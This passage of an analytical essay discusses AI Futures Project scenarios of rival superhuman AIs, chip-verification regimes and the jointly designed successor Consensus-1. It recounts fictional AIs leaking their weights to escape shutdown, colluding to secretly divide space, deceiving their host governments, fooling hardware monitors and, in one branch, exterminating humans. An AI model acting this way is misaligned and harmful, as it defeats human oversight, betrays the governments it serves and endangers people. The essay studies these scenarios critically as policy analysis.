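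The claim about hidden data centres is plausible, because machines that ran B's power grid, ports and factories would have far better information than visiting inspectors. But B would have months to falsify its records before handing them over, with its own machines helping it to hide the data centres. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't estimate how often the search would succeed, so it is unclear whether the success rate would reach the 73 per cent needed to deter B without a deposit.

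### A year of making chips

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the group behind AI 2027, covers the hardware in more detail. It also includes an important hidden copy, created when Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights because it expects OpenBrain to shut it down. In China, the copy joins forces with DeepCent's AI, later renamed Deep-2. At first the two need no successor, because neither could seize power alone and each does better by cooperating.

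The American and Chinese governments both stop running Agent-4, but it has already sent copies of its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud companies. In November 2027 it publishes the weights on the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offering help against the United States. Over a dozen countries refuse American inspections and begin to use it. Inspectors who counted only chips would have rated the few hidden copies as negligible because they had hardly any computing power, but the copies have acquired governments, weapons and data centres by persuasion.

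By December, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have enough weapons to do terrible damage but estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. They offer a settlement to Elara-3, a largely loyal American AI that will soon surpass them. Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 25 per cent, and Elara-3 will manage the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. They design Consensus-1 to enforce a public treaty on AI and also this division, which is kept secret from most of the world.

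Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and those chips must be unable to run anything else. The AIs estimate that making enough of these chips will take nearly a year. Until then, the AIs rely on measures that inspectors can check by eye.

- Countries shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power.
- Inspectors cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, so nobody can use them for training.
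- Intelligence agencies search for undeclared chips and hope to keep these below 5 per cent of the total.
- The United States conducts mass surveillance to make sure that Agent-4 isn't making more biological weapons.

The shutdown severely disrupts the economy. Serving customers had taken up 13 per cent of AI computing power, so the 10 per cent still running can meet only about three quarters of the previous demand. Later, inspectors use tamper-resistant devices on each server to confirm that nobody is using it for training, and the cables are reconnected. The first new chips arrive in the spring of 2028, and by the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips.

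The interim measures make cheating easier to detect at declared sites, but they also increase the advantage of having hidden chips elsewhere, a flaw the scenario doesn't discuss. If the declared machines are running at 10 per cent of the world's capacity, hidden chips amounting to 5 per cent would be half as powerful as all the declared machines still running. The hidden chips would also still have their fast cables, so their owner could train new systems while everyone else had stopped. Even the 1 per cent that Plan A leaves undeclared would have a tenth of the running declared machines' power.

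The permanent arrangement has a similar problem. Consensus-1 replaces the ban on AI progress with a speed limit, which a hidden project would ignore. Suppose the hidden 5 per cent doubled its effective power every six months, while the other 95 per cent doubled every year. The hidden project would catch up in a little over four years. If inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of finding it each year, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of staying hidden that long, so the search would have to last as long as the speed limit.

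In the story the deal holds, although the AIs are never entirely confident that they gave Consensus-1 the right goals. The AI Futures Project considers a collapse followed by world war just as plausible, and the story's author chose the peaceful outcome largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo says the sequence of crisis and grand treaty seems a bit too fast and too optimistic to him. The author tried endings without Consensus-1, ran into problems, and then borrowed it from AI 2027, so the two scenarios are not independent evidence that rivals would choose a joint successor.

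### What happens to the humans

Humans do much of the building and monitoring in these stories, but they can't check what Consensus-1 is designed to do. In the AI 2027 branch where Agent-5 survives, the monitors could accurately report that every chip runs Consensus-1. The hardware complies with the treaty, but the deception is in Consensus-1's instructions. Consensus-1 spends months making people rich and healthy while its robots spread across the planet. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, then uses drones to hunt down the survivors and keeps scans of its victims' brains.

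In the 2026 scenario, humanity survives and settles other galaxies but permanently loses three quarters of the resources in space. Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole deal, and the White House accepts it as the only way forward. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell the governments that host them only about the public treaty. China's government later falls, having learned too late that its own AI had betrayed it. The AI Futures Project says these leaders agreed to Consensus-1 because they thought the treaty was much narrower than it was, weren't intelligent enough to extract binding commitments from the AIs, and had few alternatives except war.

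Kokotajlo and Lifland consider one way humans might have discovered the deception. In their story about Safer-4, American officials know that DeepCent-2 is betraying China and could say so while connected to a lie detector. But China's leaders wouldn't trust a lie detector that American AIs had built, and DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged any that Chinese AIs had built.
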